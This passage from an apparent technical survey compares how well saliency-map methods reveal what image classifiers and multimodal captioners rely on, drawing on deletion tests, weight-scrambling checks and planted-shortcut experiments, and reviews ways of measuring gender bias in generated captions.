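Saliency-R1's own map, which counts only direct contributions, did best on deletion at every level. On insertion, TAM did best at 15%, and three methods were within half a point of each other at 30%. Restoring the top 5% of pixels didn't help with any of the methods. Grad-CAM and CAM did worst on deletion at every level. Their figures are identical, possibly because the two methods become the same calculation when only a linear layer lies between the features and the score.

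AttnLRP clearly beats CAM and TAM on this deletion test, but it did worse than both at matching object outlines in the ERCR paper's tests on Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model of the same family. Its combined outline score on COCO was 16.7, compared with 30.1 for CAM and 39.1 for TAM. The two tests used different models and targets, but the reversal suggests that a map's overlap with objects is a poor guide to whether its bright regions affect the output.

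TAM's weak deletion scores need careful interpretation because TAM makes maps for single words, while *Saliency-R1* tests whole responses. In Chen and colleagues' word-by-word tests, TAM had a better deletion score than both gradient methods on the same Qwen model.

### Fills, unnatural pictures and optimised scores

Deletion tests measure a region's effect directly, which is their main advantage over outlines. They also catch some failures of gradients. For example, when the beard and the snowboard are each enough for the model to produce "man", the probability of that word falls once the test has removed both.

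However, these tests measure the model's response to an altered picture, and a picture with grey patches looks unlike anything in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the mask itself can add evidence. For example, a classifier may mistake an oval restored region for a balloon. Chen and colleagues give an example of the same problem, in which Qwen2.5-VL had wrongly answered that a picture contained no truck. After EAGLE masked some regions, the model answered that there was a truck, partly hidden by "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo". The experiment counts such an answer as a correction, although the model was describing the mask as part of the scene.

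The choice of fill changes the scores. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they start from a blurred picture, which adds fewer false edges and gave every method a higher score. These reasons are sensible, but another team could choose a different fill and get different scores. A difference in score between two maps is more convincing if it holds across several fills.

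*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps did better on deletion, while spread-out maps did better on insertion because they restore more secondary information. Just making a method's grid coarser or finer can therefore improve one score and worsen the other. The paper argues for deletion because it starts from the real photograph, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image.

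*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores. In its insertion tests on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, occlusion maps scored below a random ranking for three of four classifiers, although occlusion directly measures the effect of removing each patch. Occlusion measures that effect in an otherwise complete photograph, whereas insertion starts with a nearly empty one.

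Studies also differ in how much they remove. Some remove every pixel, while others stop at 50%, 30% or 3.6%, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023). The ERCR paper stops at 30% in its main results because larger masks produce less natural pictures and the score stops changing as more is removed.

Finally, developers can optimise for the scores. EAGLE searches for the regions that score best, and *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* builds the scores into a model's training. A good score then shows that covering those regions with that fill lowers the probability, but the model may not have relied on them in the original photograph, since a search over thousands of masked pictures can also find combinations that confuse the model for other reasons. Scoring the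 finished map with a different fill and different region boundaries would be a fairer test.

A reviewer checking one suspect word does not need the curves. They can paint out the snowboard with two or three different fills, keep the caption prefix fixed, and compare the change in the model's score for "man" with the change from painting out an equally large patch of snow.

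## Testing maps on models whose faults are known

Nobody knows in advance what a word from an ordinary captioner depends on, so its saliency map can't be checked against a correct answer. Researchers get around this by building a model with a known fault and checking whether its maps reveal it. An object's outline in a real photograph is not necessarily the correct map, so *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses constructed images, with circles, squares and triangles placed on busy scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Its models name the shapes with about 99% accuracy, which the paper takes as a sign that they use the shape and not the background.

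### Scrambling the weights

The simplest known fault is a model that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the first. At each stage they made a new map of the same photograph and compared it with the original map. A map that reflects what the model learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could memorise but not apply to new pictures, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

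Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the model's weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the ranking of pixels by signed value lost all relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. The image's edges stay visible because both methods multiply the gradients by the image. Anyone who draws these maps with absolute values would not notice that the model's learned weights were gone.

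An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures very similar to some of the maps. Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. Its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed, according to one measure of visual similarity, the structural similarity index (SSIM).

LRP matters here because Sun and colleagues use it on captioners. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that the bird's structure also remained visible in LRP maps after several blocks were scrambled. A contrastive version of LRP removed much of that structure, which is another reason to map "man" minus "woman" rather than "man" alone.

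### Objections to the scrambling test

Guided backpropagation and LRP do badly on tests that randomize the model's weights but well on tests that alter the image. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced highlighted regions with blurred copies, and both methods clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the randomization test, which uses SSIM to compare maps from before and after randomization and treats low similarity as a good result. SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, so two maps of pure noise score near zero, which gives noisy gradient maps an advantage.

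Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should be blank in the map both before and after randomization. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In one such network, the output scores after randomizing a layer still correlated with the original scores. These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they are a weaker defence of a map that looks the same when every layer is random.

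Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the photographs used in these checks. Most contain one centred object, so a random network and a trained one may both produce a map of that object, and their agreement is weak evidence about the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one. The plain gradient also passed, and Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test is too weak to separate methods.

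Researchers still test maps by scrambling the model's weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) does this, but leaves out SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. The test can catch a method that ignores the model, but it does not show whether the method would expose a particular fault in a working model.

### A planted tag, stripe or blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted such faults in classifiers for three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading knee X-rays for arthritis, and naming ten breeds of dog. They added an artificial signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. If the tag appears only on the pre-puberty hands, a network can learn to identify that class by the tag instead of the bones.

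To confirm that a network had learned this, they took images without the signal that it assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many moved to the favoured class $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{model predicts } j \text{ for } x + \text{signal} \,\big|\, \text{model does not predict } j \text{ for } x\big)$$

If adding the tag turns 90 out of 100 such hands into "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. A model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. These thresholds separate the two groups clearly but exclude models that rely moderately on a signal, which may well be the typical case in practice.

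The researchers tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM or LRP. They compared maps using SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | Test images | Maps compared | Meaning of a high value |
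|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | With the signal | Spurious model's map and an ideal map that marks only the signal | The method finds the signal |
| Cause for concern | Without the signal | Spurious model's map and normal model's map | The spurious model's map looks normal |
| False alarm | With the signal | Normal model's map and spurious model's map | The normal model looks faulty |

A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's map directly with the ideal map for the spurious one. These are the results for hand X-rays:

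| Measure | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
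| False alarm, against the ideal map | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

When the tester used tagged images, the maps highlighted the tag reasonably well. The known-signal values were somewhat lower for knees (0.47 to 0.76) and higher for dogs (0.71 to 0.88). Despite its failure with scrambled weights, guided backpropagation did best on all three tasks, but it also had the highest false-alarm values on each.

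The false alarms are the most worrying result. In the dog pictures, the normal model's gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map for a model that relies on the tag. Maps from the model that did rely on the tag scored 0.71, so a reviewer comparing the two would have had slightly more reason to suspect the normal model.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret, because 0.37 is weak similarity on Adebayo and colleagues' own scale, which means the two models' maps differed a good deal. They conclude from these values that maps don't warn of an unknown signal. This is still reasonable, because a reviewer normally has only one model and cannot compare its map with that of a normal counterpart, and two normal networks may also produce different maps. A map also cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture.

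For blur, the known-signal values ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. Another table in the paper reports 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on hand X-rays, using a measure with a different name that also appears to compare maps with the ideal. The paper does not explain why these values are so much higher, so the exact size of the failure is uncertain.

### Why a visible tag lights up either way

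A tag is easy to find with these methods because it is small, has sharp edges and sits in one place. A bright patch on it is enough to identify it. Blur is harder to identify because it removes edges and covers the whole background, so the model relies on missing detail. Even a perfect map could only mark the background, and a reader might then suspect the grass or the sky rather than the blur.

The same sharp edges probably cause the false alarms. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test photographs where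 the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

The researchers then made maps of test photographs with and without the watermark, using integrated gradients, two versions of LRP and two other methods. For each map, they divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, whichever version the network had been trained on. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the network had been trained on the uneven or the even version explained 2% or 3%. The watermark's importance was highest in networks trained without any watermarks.

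Brightness was part of the reason. When the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had large values, LRP with the ε-rule gave the watermark less importance than it gave the same area of the photograph without the watermark. The pictures looked the same to a person, and the networks classified them about equally well.

These findings may overstate the problem for signed maps, because Clark and colleagues took absolute values and the 2018 scrambling study found that the change was in the signs. A network trained on the even version may also need to process the watermark to discount it and recognise the animal underneath. A bright watermark on the map could then accurately reflect the network's calculation without indicating a shortcut. The horse photographs discussed earlier are another counterexample, since the map highlighted the source tag only for the classifier that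 relied on it.

Some evidence supports Grad-CAM, which neither study tested. *ViG-Bias* (2024) applied it to a classifier for blond hair and measured how much the maps overlapped with the hair and with the face. When the learned correlation conflicted with the true label, the maps overlapped significantly more with the face. The researchers already knew which two regions to compare, so this result supports using Grad-CAM when the signal is known.

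When a separate network is trained to draw the maps, they can miss a fault in a model that the network was not trained on. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), researchers added a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses and fine-tuned a vision transformer on them. A map-drawing network trained on the original transformer at first highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses. Its maps moved to the circle only as the researchers refined them against the fine-tuned transformer.

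### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told only one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw the model's predictions alone, SmoothGrad maps, or one of two other kinds of explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

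One of the other explanations was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, such as "tag". The other was a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
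| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who had not been warned did not conclusively reject the spurious model with any of the explanations. Those who saw maps gave it a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale. This was significantly lower, in the statistical sense, than the median of 4 from those who saw only predictions, so the maps apparently made people less confident in the model without convincing them that it was faulty. A warning did not lower the rating for maps any further. Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV has an advantage here because it can score the suspected signal by name, while the reader of a map has to notice the signal and judge its importance.

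Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and a recommendation only indirectly measures whether someone found the fault. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which participants studied explanations and then predicted a classifier's decisions. One of the classifiers had learned from deliberately biased pictures of huskies and wolves. A control group received maps of what stands out visually in each picture, which contain no information about the classifier. This group predicted the classifier's decisions worse than people who had received no explanation. The result suggests that a map resembling an edge detector's output can be worse than no map, though it does not show that real saliency maps are useless.

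### Choosing the suspect first

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from their experiments that, to confirm that a model relies on a visible signal, a reviewer has to choose the signal first, make maps of images that contain it, and compute them for the class that the signal favours. For a captioner, the maps are computed for a word instead of a class. To test whether snowboards lead a captioner to write "man", a reviewer would collect photographs of women with snowboards and map the score for "man" at the position of the gender word, even where the captioner wrote "woman". Maps of office scenes would not help because the scenes contain no snowboards. Nor would a map for the word "snowboard", which ought to highlight the board whether or not it affects the gender word.

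The false alarms also make a control necessary. If the board is just as bright in maps from a captioner that does not link snowboards with men, its brightness is not evidence of the link. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) makes this kind of comparison systematic. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses a statistical test to compare three models' rankings over a whole dataset. According to the paper, most map-based analyses of shortcuts examine images one at a time and have no such test.

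The rule is little help when nobody suspects the signal. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, suggest looking for it in the training images. Their method finds training images that would push the model's weights in the same direction as the test image, then uses gradients to mark the pixels responsible for the match. They report that it exposed shortcuts based on planted patches that conventional maps missed. The method can reveal a patch that is absent from the test photograph because the patch is in the training images, but a person must still recognise it as irrelevant.

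### From classifiers to captioners

All of these planted-artefact experiments used classifiers. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a captioner in *Which Modality Decides?*, where they replaced the word output of Gemma-3-4B, a multimodal language model, with a small classifier. They tested three shortcuts: a 3 × 3-pixel marker in the corner of the picture, which indicated the digit 0; a hospital tag on chest X-rays, which indicated "abnormal"; and a line of text that gave away the digit. They kept only cases in which the model followed the shortcut against the other evidence, so they knew what a correct map would show.

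They measured the overlap between each method's highlighted area and the shortcut, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Corner marker | Hospital tag | Line of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| EAGLE | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| MultiViz | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

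Gradient times input missed both visual shortcuts entirely. EAGLE's low scores may partly reflect the size of its regions. Even an 8 × 8-pixel region containing the whole 3 × 3 marker would have an overlap of only 9/64, or 0.14. Hasić and colleagues' counterfactual method searches for small, realistic edits that change the model's answer and treats the edited area as the explanation. It takes 45 to 71 seconds per input, and the test groups had at most 15 inputs each.

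The same study also tried to detect shortcuts without specifying them in advance, by flagging predictions that relied on the image or the text to an unusual degree. At the chosen threshold, this flagged every case with a visual shortcut and no normal cases, but the shortcuts appeared in only 2% or 6% of the inputs. Hasić and colleagues warn that a common shortcut may look typical. A captioner that uses the surroundings to choose gender words would do so in a large share of its captions, so this method might miss it.

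Some findings from classifiers should carry over to captioners, because the gradient methods use the same arithmetic for both. A bright, sharp-edged snowboard can therefore stand out in the map for "man" whether or not it affected the word. The failure on blur should carry over too, for instance to a captioner that responds to the lighting or colour of a scene.

The task is also harder with captioners because a captioner has to recognise the snowboard to mention it, so even an unbiased one will process it thoroughly, whereas a hospital tag has no legitimate use in judging a hand. Real captioners also tend to rely only partly on such cues, unlike classifiers with a spurious score above 0.85. The fault may also lie in the text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a planted-shortcut test for text classifiers, in which researchers insert known cue words, verify that the model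 uses them, and check whether attribution scores rank them near the top. The same design could test attribution scores for the words in a captioner's prefix.

A multimodal model may ignore the picture. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found that whenever LLaVA-Med-7B answered a question about a chest X-ray, it said "yes", even when they swapped in another patient's X-ray. They did not test saliency maps, but a bright region in a heatmap for that "yes" would not explain the answer.

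Captioners do have some advantages. A reviewer can hold the prefix fixed and map the difference between two words, which none of the planted-tag studies did, and real shortcuts such as snowboards and kitchens are much larger than a corner marker. We don't know whether these advantages are enough, because nobody seems to have planted a shortcut in a captioner that writes free text and checked its word maps. A simple experiment would be to add a tag to training photographs whose captions say "man", fine-tune the captioner, and confirm that adding the tag to photographs of women raises the probability of "man". The maps for "man" should then mark the tag, while those of a captioner trained with the tag equally on men and women should not.

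The confirmation step in that experiment uses no map, so a reviewer who has already settled on a suspect may not need one.

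## Measuring bias by hiding objects and counting words

A reviewer who suspects that an object biases captions can hide it in many photographs and count how the captions change. A reviewer with no particular object in mind can still look for bias in the captions, using only the gender that annotators recorded for the person in each photograph. These methods estimate how strongly a captioner's words depend on an object, or on gender, across a collection, but they do not show which part of a given photograph produced "man".

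### Hide and Seek

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, automated the hiding. Their method, published in October 2026, needs no object labels, outlines or access to the captioner's weights. It relies on SigLIP, a separate model that scores how well an image matches a text. For the object "tie", it works as follows:

1. SigLIP ranks a collection of photographs by their similarity to phrases such as "a photo of a tie", and the program keeps the top 50.
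2. The program divides each photograph into square patches and selects those that match "tie" unusually well, typically about 7% of them.
3. It fills the selected patches in up to seven ways, including black, blur and noise. It keeps the version whose difference from the original, as SigLIP represents it, comes closest to "tie".
4. The captioner describes the original photograph $x$ and the masked one $\tilde{x}$, and the program compares the gender words in the two captions.

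The comparison uses a gender score, which adds up the probabilities of the male words in a caption ("man", "he", "his" and so on) and subtracts those of the female words:

$$G(x) = \sum_{w \,\in\, \text{male}} p(w) - \sum_{w \,\in\, \text{female}} p(w), \qquad \text{effect of the tie} = G(x) - G(\tilde{x})$$

A positive effect means that the tie pushes the caption towards male words. The program ranks objects by their average effect over the photographs divided by the standard deviation of that effect, which favours consistent effects. An object with an average effect of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05 therefore ranks above one with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

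Tokas and colleagues tested ten captioners, from older recurrent models to GPT-4o, on 10,780 COCO photographs of men and women. They scored 79 kinds of object and listed the 20 most male-leaning and the 20 most female-leaning for each captioner. These objects appeared on the most lists:

| Male-leaning | Captioners | Female-leaning | Captioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 9 of 10 | Cake | 7 of 10 |
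| Toaster | 8 | Hair dryer | 6 |
| Backpack | 7 | Teddy bear | 6 |
| Sandwich | 7 | Carrot | 6 |
| Bottle | 6 | Umbrella | 6 |

Some of this agreement could be chance. If every list held 20 random objects, one or two of the 79 would probably reach six of the ten male lists, and one or two would probably reach six of the female lists. An object would reach nine lists in fewer than one in 300 such experiments. The result for ties is therefore solid, but appearing on six lists is only weak evidence. Toasters and hair dryers are also among the rarest objects in COCO, so some of their 50 photographs may not contain one.

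The three captioners that associated cake more with men were LLaVA, BakLLaVA and GPT-4o, the only large multimodal language models in the test. Three models are too few to establish a difference between old and new designs, but stereotypes found in older captioners may not carry over to newer ones.

An appendix to the paper states that the captioning scores correlate on average with independent measures of bias, but gives no number. The published correlations are for image classifiers. To calculate them, the researchers hid each feature using segmented outlines and compared the resulting ranking with the one from Hide and Seek, which had to find the features without outlines. The rank correlation was 0.42 to 0.62 for photographs of celebrities and 0.26 to 0.34 for everyday scenes, which are closer to what captioners describe. Older concept-based methods did worse on both.

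Both rankings come from hiding parts of the image, so any distortion from the fill affects both. To address this, Tokas and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs with a planted coloured block that indicated the class, and varied how often the block appeared. As the classifiers came to rely on the block, the scores for real features fell, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on the two datasets. This is good evidence for the method on classifiers, but no one has run the equivalent test on a captioner.

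The method also has two acknowledged limits. When SigLIP represents two ideas almost identically, hiding one partly hides the other. The program cannot hide anything that has no specific location in the picture, such as lighting or happiness. Saliency maps share this second limit and did badly on planted blur.

### Is a tie context or appearance?

Unlike a cake on a table, a tie is on the person's body, so the pointing game would count a map for "man" that peaks on the tie as a hit. Hide and Seek lists the same tie as a sign of gender bias. The two methods can therefore lead to opposite judgments of a captioner even when their results fully agree on what it relied on.

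The score may exaggerate the effect of ties. Suppose a captioner describes a photograph as "a man adjusting his tie", with probabilities of 0.9 for "man" and 0.8 for "his", which add up to a gender score of 1.7. With the tie hidden, the caption might become "a man in a suit", again with 0.9 for "man". The score falls to 0.9, and the method attributes an effect of 0.8 to the tie, although the probability of "man" is unchanged and the score fell only because the new caption doesn't contain "his". Measuring the probability of one word after a fixed prefix, as in the deletion tests, would separate changes in that probability from changes in the number of gendered words.

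Most people in COCO who wear ties are probably men, so in most of the 50 photographs the tie supports the correct word. Photographs of women in ties would be more informative. If hiding the tie changes the caption from "man" to "woman", the tie overrode the evidence of the woman's face and body, which few people would accept in a captioner. If the captioner writes "woman" with or without the tie visible, the tie is one clue among several, like the dresses that Burns and colleagues discussed.

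### Guessing gender from the rest of the caption

Hide and Seek examines gender words, but a caption can be stereotyped in its other words as well. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, measured this with a leakage test:

1. Replace every gender word in the captions with a placeholder, so that "a woman holding an umbrella" becomes "a [gender] holding an umbrella".
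2. Train a text classifier to guess the recorded gender from what remains, using equal numbers of men and women.
3. Do the same with the human captions, after replacing words that the captioner never uses, because a richer vocabulary would otherwise give the human captions more clues.
4. Subtract the human score from the captioner's.

The score counts only correct guesses and weights each by the classifier's confidence $s_i$ in it:

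$$\text{leakage} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{guess } i \text{ is right}]$$

A classifier with no clues is right half the time with a confidence of 0.5, so captions without leakage score 25. A positive difference in step 4 means the captioner amplified the bias in human captions.

Equalizer, which Burns and colleagues trained to choose gender words based on the person in the image, produced surprising results. NIC is an early recurrent captioner, NIC+ is the version used as the control for Equalizer, and OSCAR is a later transformer.

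| Captioner | Gender errors (%) | Leakage, captioner | Leakage, human captions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 14.3 | 43.2 | 39.5 | 3.7 |
| NIC+ | 12.9 | 46.7 | 39.5 | 7.2 |
| Equalizer | 7.7 | 51.3 | 39.5 | 11.8 |
| OSCAR | 1.4 | 48.5 | 39.3 | 9.2 |

Equalizer made far fewer gender errors than NIC+, but the non-gendered words in its captions were better predictors of gender. It had the highest leakage of the nine captioners tested, including when Hirota and colleagues used two other text encoders. They suggest that once Equalizer predicts a gender, it tends to add words strongly associated with that gender, even for things that are not in the picture.

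Part of the increase may come from captioners making fewer gender errors rather than stereotyping more. A captioner that mistakes a woman for a man may also mention a tie or a truck, and those words mislead the classifier. Gender errors therefore lower leakage. If the remaining words match the stereotype of the chosen gender in 80% of captions, then with an error rate of 12.9% the classifier could guess the true gender in 0.8 × 87.1% + 0.2 × 12.9% = 72.3% of cases. With an error rate of 7.7%, it could do so in 75.4%, even though the captioner stereotypes just as much. Error rates cannot fully explain the differences in leakage, because OSCAR makes far fewer errors than Equalizer and has lower leakage.

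Hirota and colleagues also hid parts of the photographs to find where the leakage came from. For OSCAR, hiding the object most strongly correlated with gender lowered leakage from 48.5 to 46.2. Hiding the person lowered it to 39.7, and hiding both lowered it to 39.0. An older captioner with attention showed the same pattern, and hiding both lowered its leakage from 44.4 to 37.2. With both hidden, each model kept about 60% of its leakage above 25, which the researchers attribute largely to the language model.

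That conclusion goes too far, because both parts of the captioner contribute. A language model may well produce stereotyped phrases more often than others, but without any clue from the photograph it cannot match the stereotype to the person in it. If the classifier still predicts the recorded gender better than chance, the masked photographs must contain information about gender. They plausibly do, since the researchers hid only one kind of object, and the rest of a kitchen or a baseball field stayed visible. The shape of the masked area may also be a clue. The language model can turn such clues into stereotyped wording.

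The finding that a single object accounts for little of the leakage is compatible with Hide and Seek. Leakage concerns the words that remain after the gender words are removed, while Hide and Seek measures the gender words themselves. Hide and Seek also only ranks objects, so the top-ranked object could still have a small effect.

### From object to gender, or from gender to object

A captioner may write "woman" because the image contains a knife, or mention the knife because the image contains a woman. Leakage does not distinguish these cases, which need different remedies. A developer would add photographs of men with knives for the first and photographs of women with other objects for the second. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) introduces a measure for each direction.

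For the direction from gender to object, they hide the gender words as before and measure how well a classifier guesses the gender. They then multiply its performance $Q$ by a ratio of frequencies:

$$B = Q \cdot \frac{P(\text{object})}{P(\text{gender})}$$

By Bayes' theorem, this approximates how likely the object is to appear in the caption, given the gender. For the opposite direction, they hide the object words, let the classifier guess the object and invert the ratio. The final score compares the captioner with human writers:

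$$D = \frac{B_{\text{captioner}} - B_{\text{human}}}{B_{\text{captioner}} + B_{\text{human}}}$$

If $B$ is 0.3 for the captioner and 0.2 for human captions, $D$ is 0.2, which the paper multiplies by 100 to get 20. The approximation treats the object as the only informative word in the sentence. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the score can be too high or too low when other words carry bias.

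| Captioner | From gender to object | From object to gender |
|---|---|---|
| NIC | −43.7 | 27.4 |
| Equalizer | −8.9 | 25.5 |

By this measure, Equalizer barely reduced the influence of objects on the gender word. Gender influenced the choice of objects considerably more than in NIC, though the negative score means that its influence was still weaker than in human captions. All 13 captioners in the study scored below zero for the influence of gender on objects, and eight scored above zero for the influence of objects on gender.

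NIC+ would be a better baseline than NIC because, like Equalizer, it had extra training on photographs with gender labels. In the leakage results above, that training accounts for 3.5 of the 8.1 points that separate NIC from Equalizer. A comparison with NIC+ would show how much of the change comes from Equalizer's special losses.

The numbers also depend on the text classifier. When Nair and colleagues repeated the leakage test with six encoders trained from scratch, Equalizer's amplification ranged from 4.1 to −4.6 points, so even its sign was uncertain. Their own score for the influence of objects on gender stayed positive for Equalizer, between 14 and 35. But for two other captioners, BLIP and Att2In, the scores in the main results and an appendix have the same size but opposite signs. The broad pattern across captioners is more trustworthy than the result for any one captioner.

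### Error gaps in current models

Gender errors on clear photographs have become rare. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (September 2026), Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia tested six openly available multimodal language models on 2,130 COCO photographs, half of men and half of women. They subtracted the error rate for women from the rate for men, so a negative gap means more errors on women.

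They also tested pronouns with VisoGender, a set of photographs of people at work. Given a photograph and the words "The doctor and", the test checks whether the model gives "his" or "her" the higher probability. In one version, the pronoun leads to an object, such as the doctor's stethoscope. In the other, it leads to a second person in the photograph, such as the patient. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, without any examples in the prompt:

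| Model | Captions | Pronoun before an object | Pronoun before a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −0.94 | −2.90 | −8.89 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.09 | −27.54 | −45.36 |
| Idefics3 | −1.69 | −1.45 | −8.10 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −0.09 | 13.04 | 35.91 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.00 | −4.35 | −3.36 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.19 | 2.90 | 3.64 |

The largest gap in captions, −1.69, amounts to 18 more errors on 1,065 women than on 1,065 men. No model gave more than 1.8% of the women the wrong gender. In the study by Burns and colleagues, which used a harder set of photographs, the captioner with ordinary training gave 34.1% of the women the wrong gender.

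Captions with only neutral words count as correct. Phi-3.5 names a gender in 21% of its captions, which helps explain its very low error rate, while MiniCPM does so in 91%. However, leaving out the neutral captions does not reveal a large gap between women and men. Idefics3 gets the gender wrong in 2.2% of the captions that give a gender for a woman and 0.1% of those that give one for a man.

The neutral captions contain a difference that the error gap does not measure. Idefics3 names a gender for 82% of women but only 65% of men, Qwen3-VL for 83% and 72%, and InternVL3.5 for 60% and 49%. All three models more often describe a man than a woman as simply a "person". No individual caption is wrong, and a saliency map for "woman" could peak on the woman's face every time.

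The photographs were also easy, because Xiang and colleagues kept only those showing one person whose gender was clear to annotators and consistent across the human captions. That rule excludes people such as distant snowboarders in helmets, whose gender a model would be most likely to guess from the scene. *BioPro* (2025) uses 3,410 COCO photographs in which annotators could not tell the person's gender, and counts how many captions state one anyway. A low rate is good, provided the model still states gender when it is visible. This count includes guesses that the usual error measure misses, because an unclear photograph has no correct answer to compare them with.

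Pronouns produce larger gaps partly because the test leaves the model no neutral option. A model that would normally write "The doctor and a patient" still has to rank "his" against "her". The prefix also contains the word "doctor", which can evoke a stereotype whatever the photograph shows. The results do not separate these causes, but repeating the test with a blank image would show how much the wording contributes. The first version has only 69 photographs of each gender, so a gap of 2.90 points amounts to two photographs, and MiniCPM's gap of 27.54 points amounts to 19.

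### Examples in the prompt

Developers often put a few captioned photographs into the prompt to show a model what they want. Xiang and colleagues found that the gender of the people in these examples shifts the bias. With eight female examples, MiniCPM's gap on pronouns before an object changed from −27.5 to 27.2 points. Qwen-VL's error rate for women on pronouns before a person was 85.5% after eight male examples and 9.7% after eight female ones.

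The shifts in captions were much smaller. Phi-3.5's gap moved from −0.09 to −1.88 points with male examples and to 2.14 with female ones. Because every example contained a gender word, its captions named a gender about 90% of the time with either kind of example, compared with 21% without any, so there were far more chances for error. The examples hardly changed Qwen3-VL's captions.

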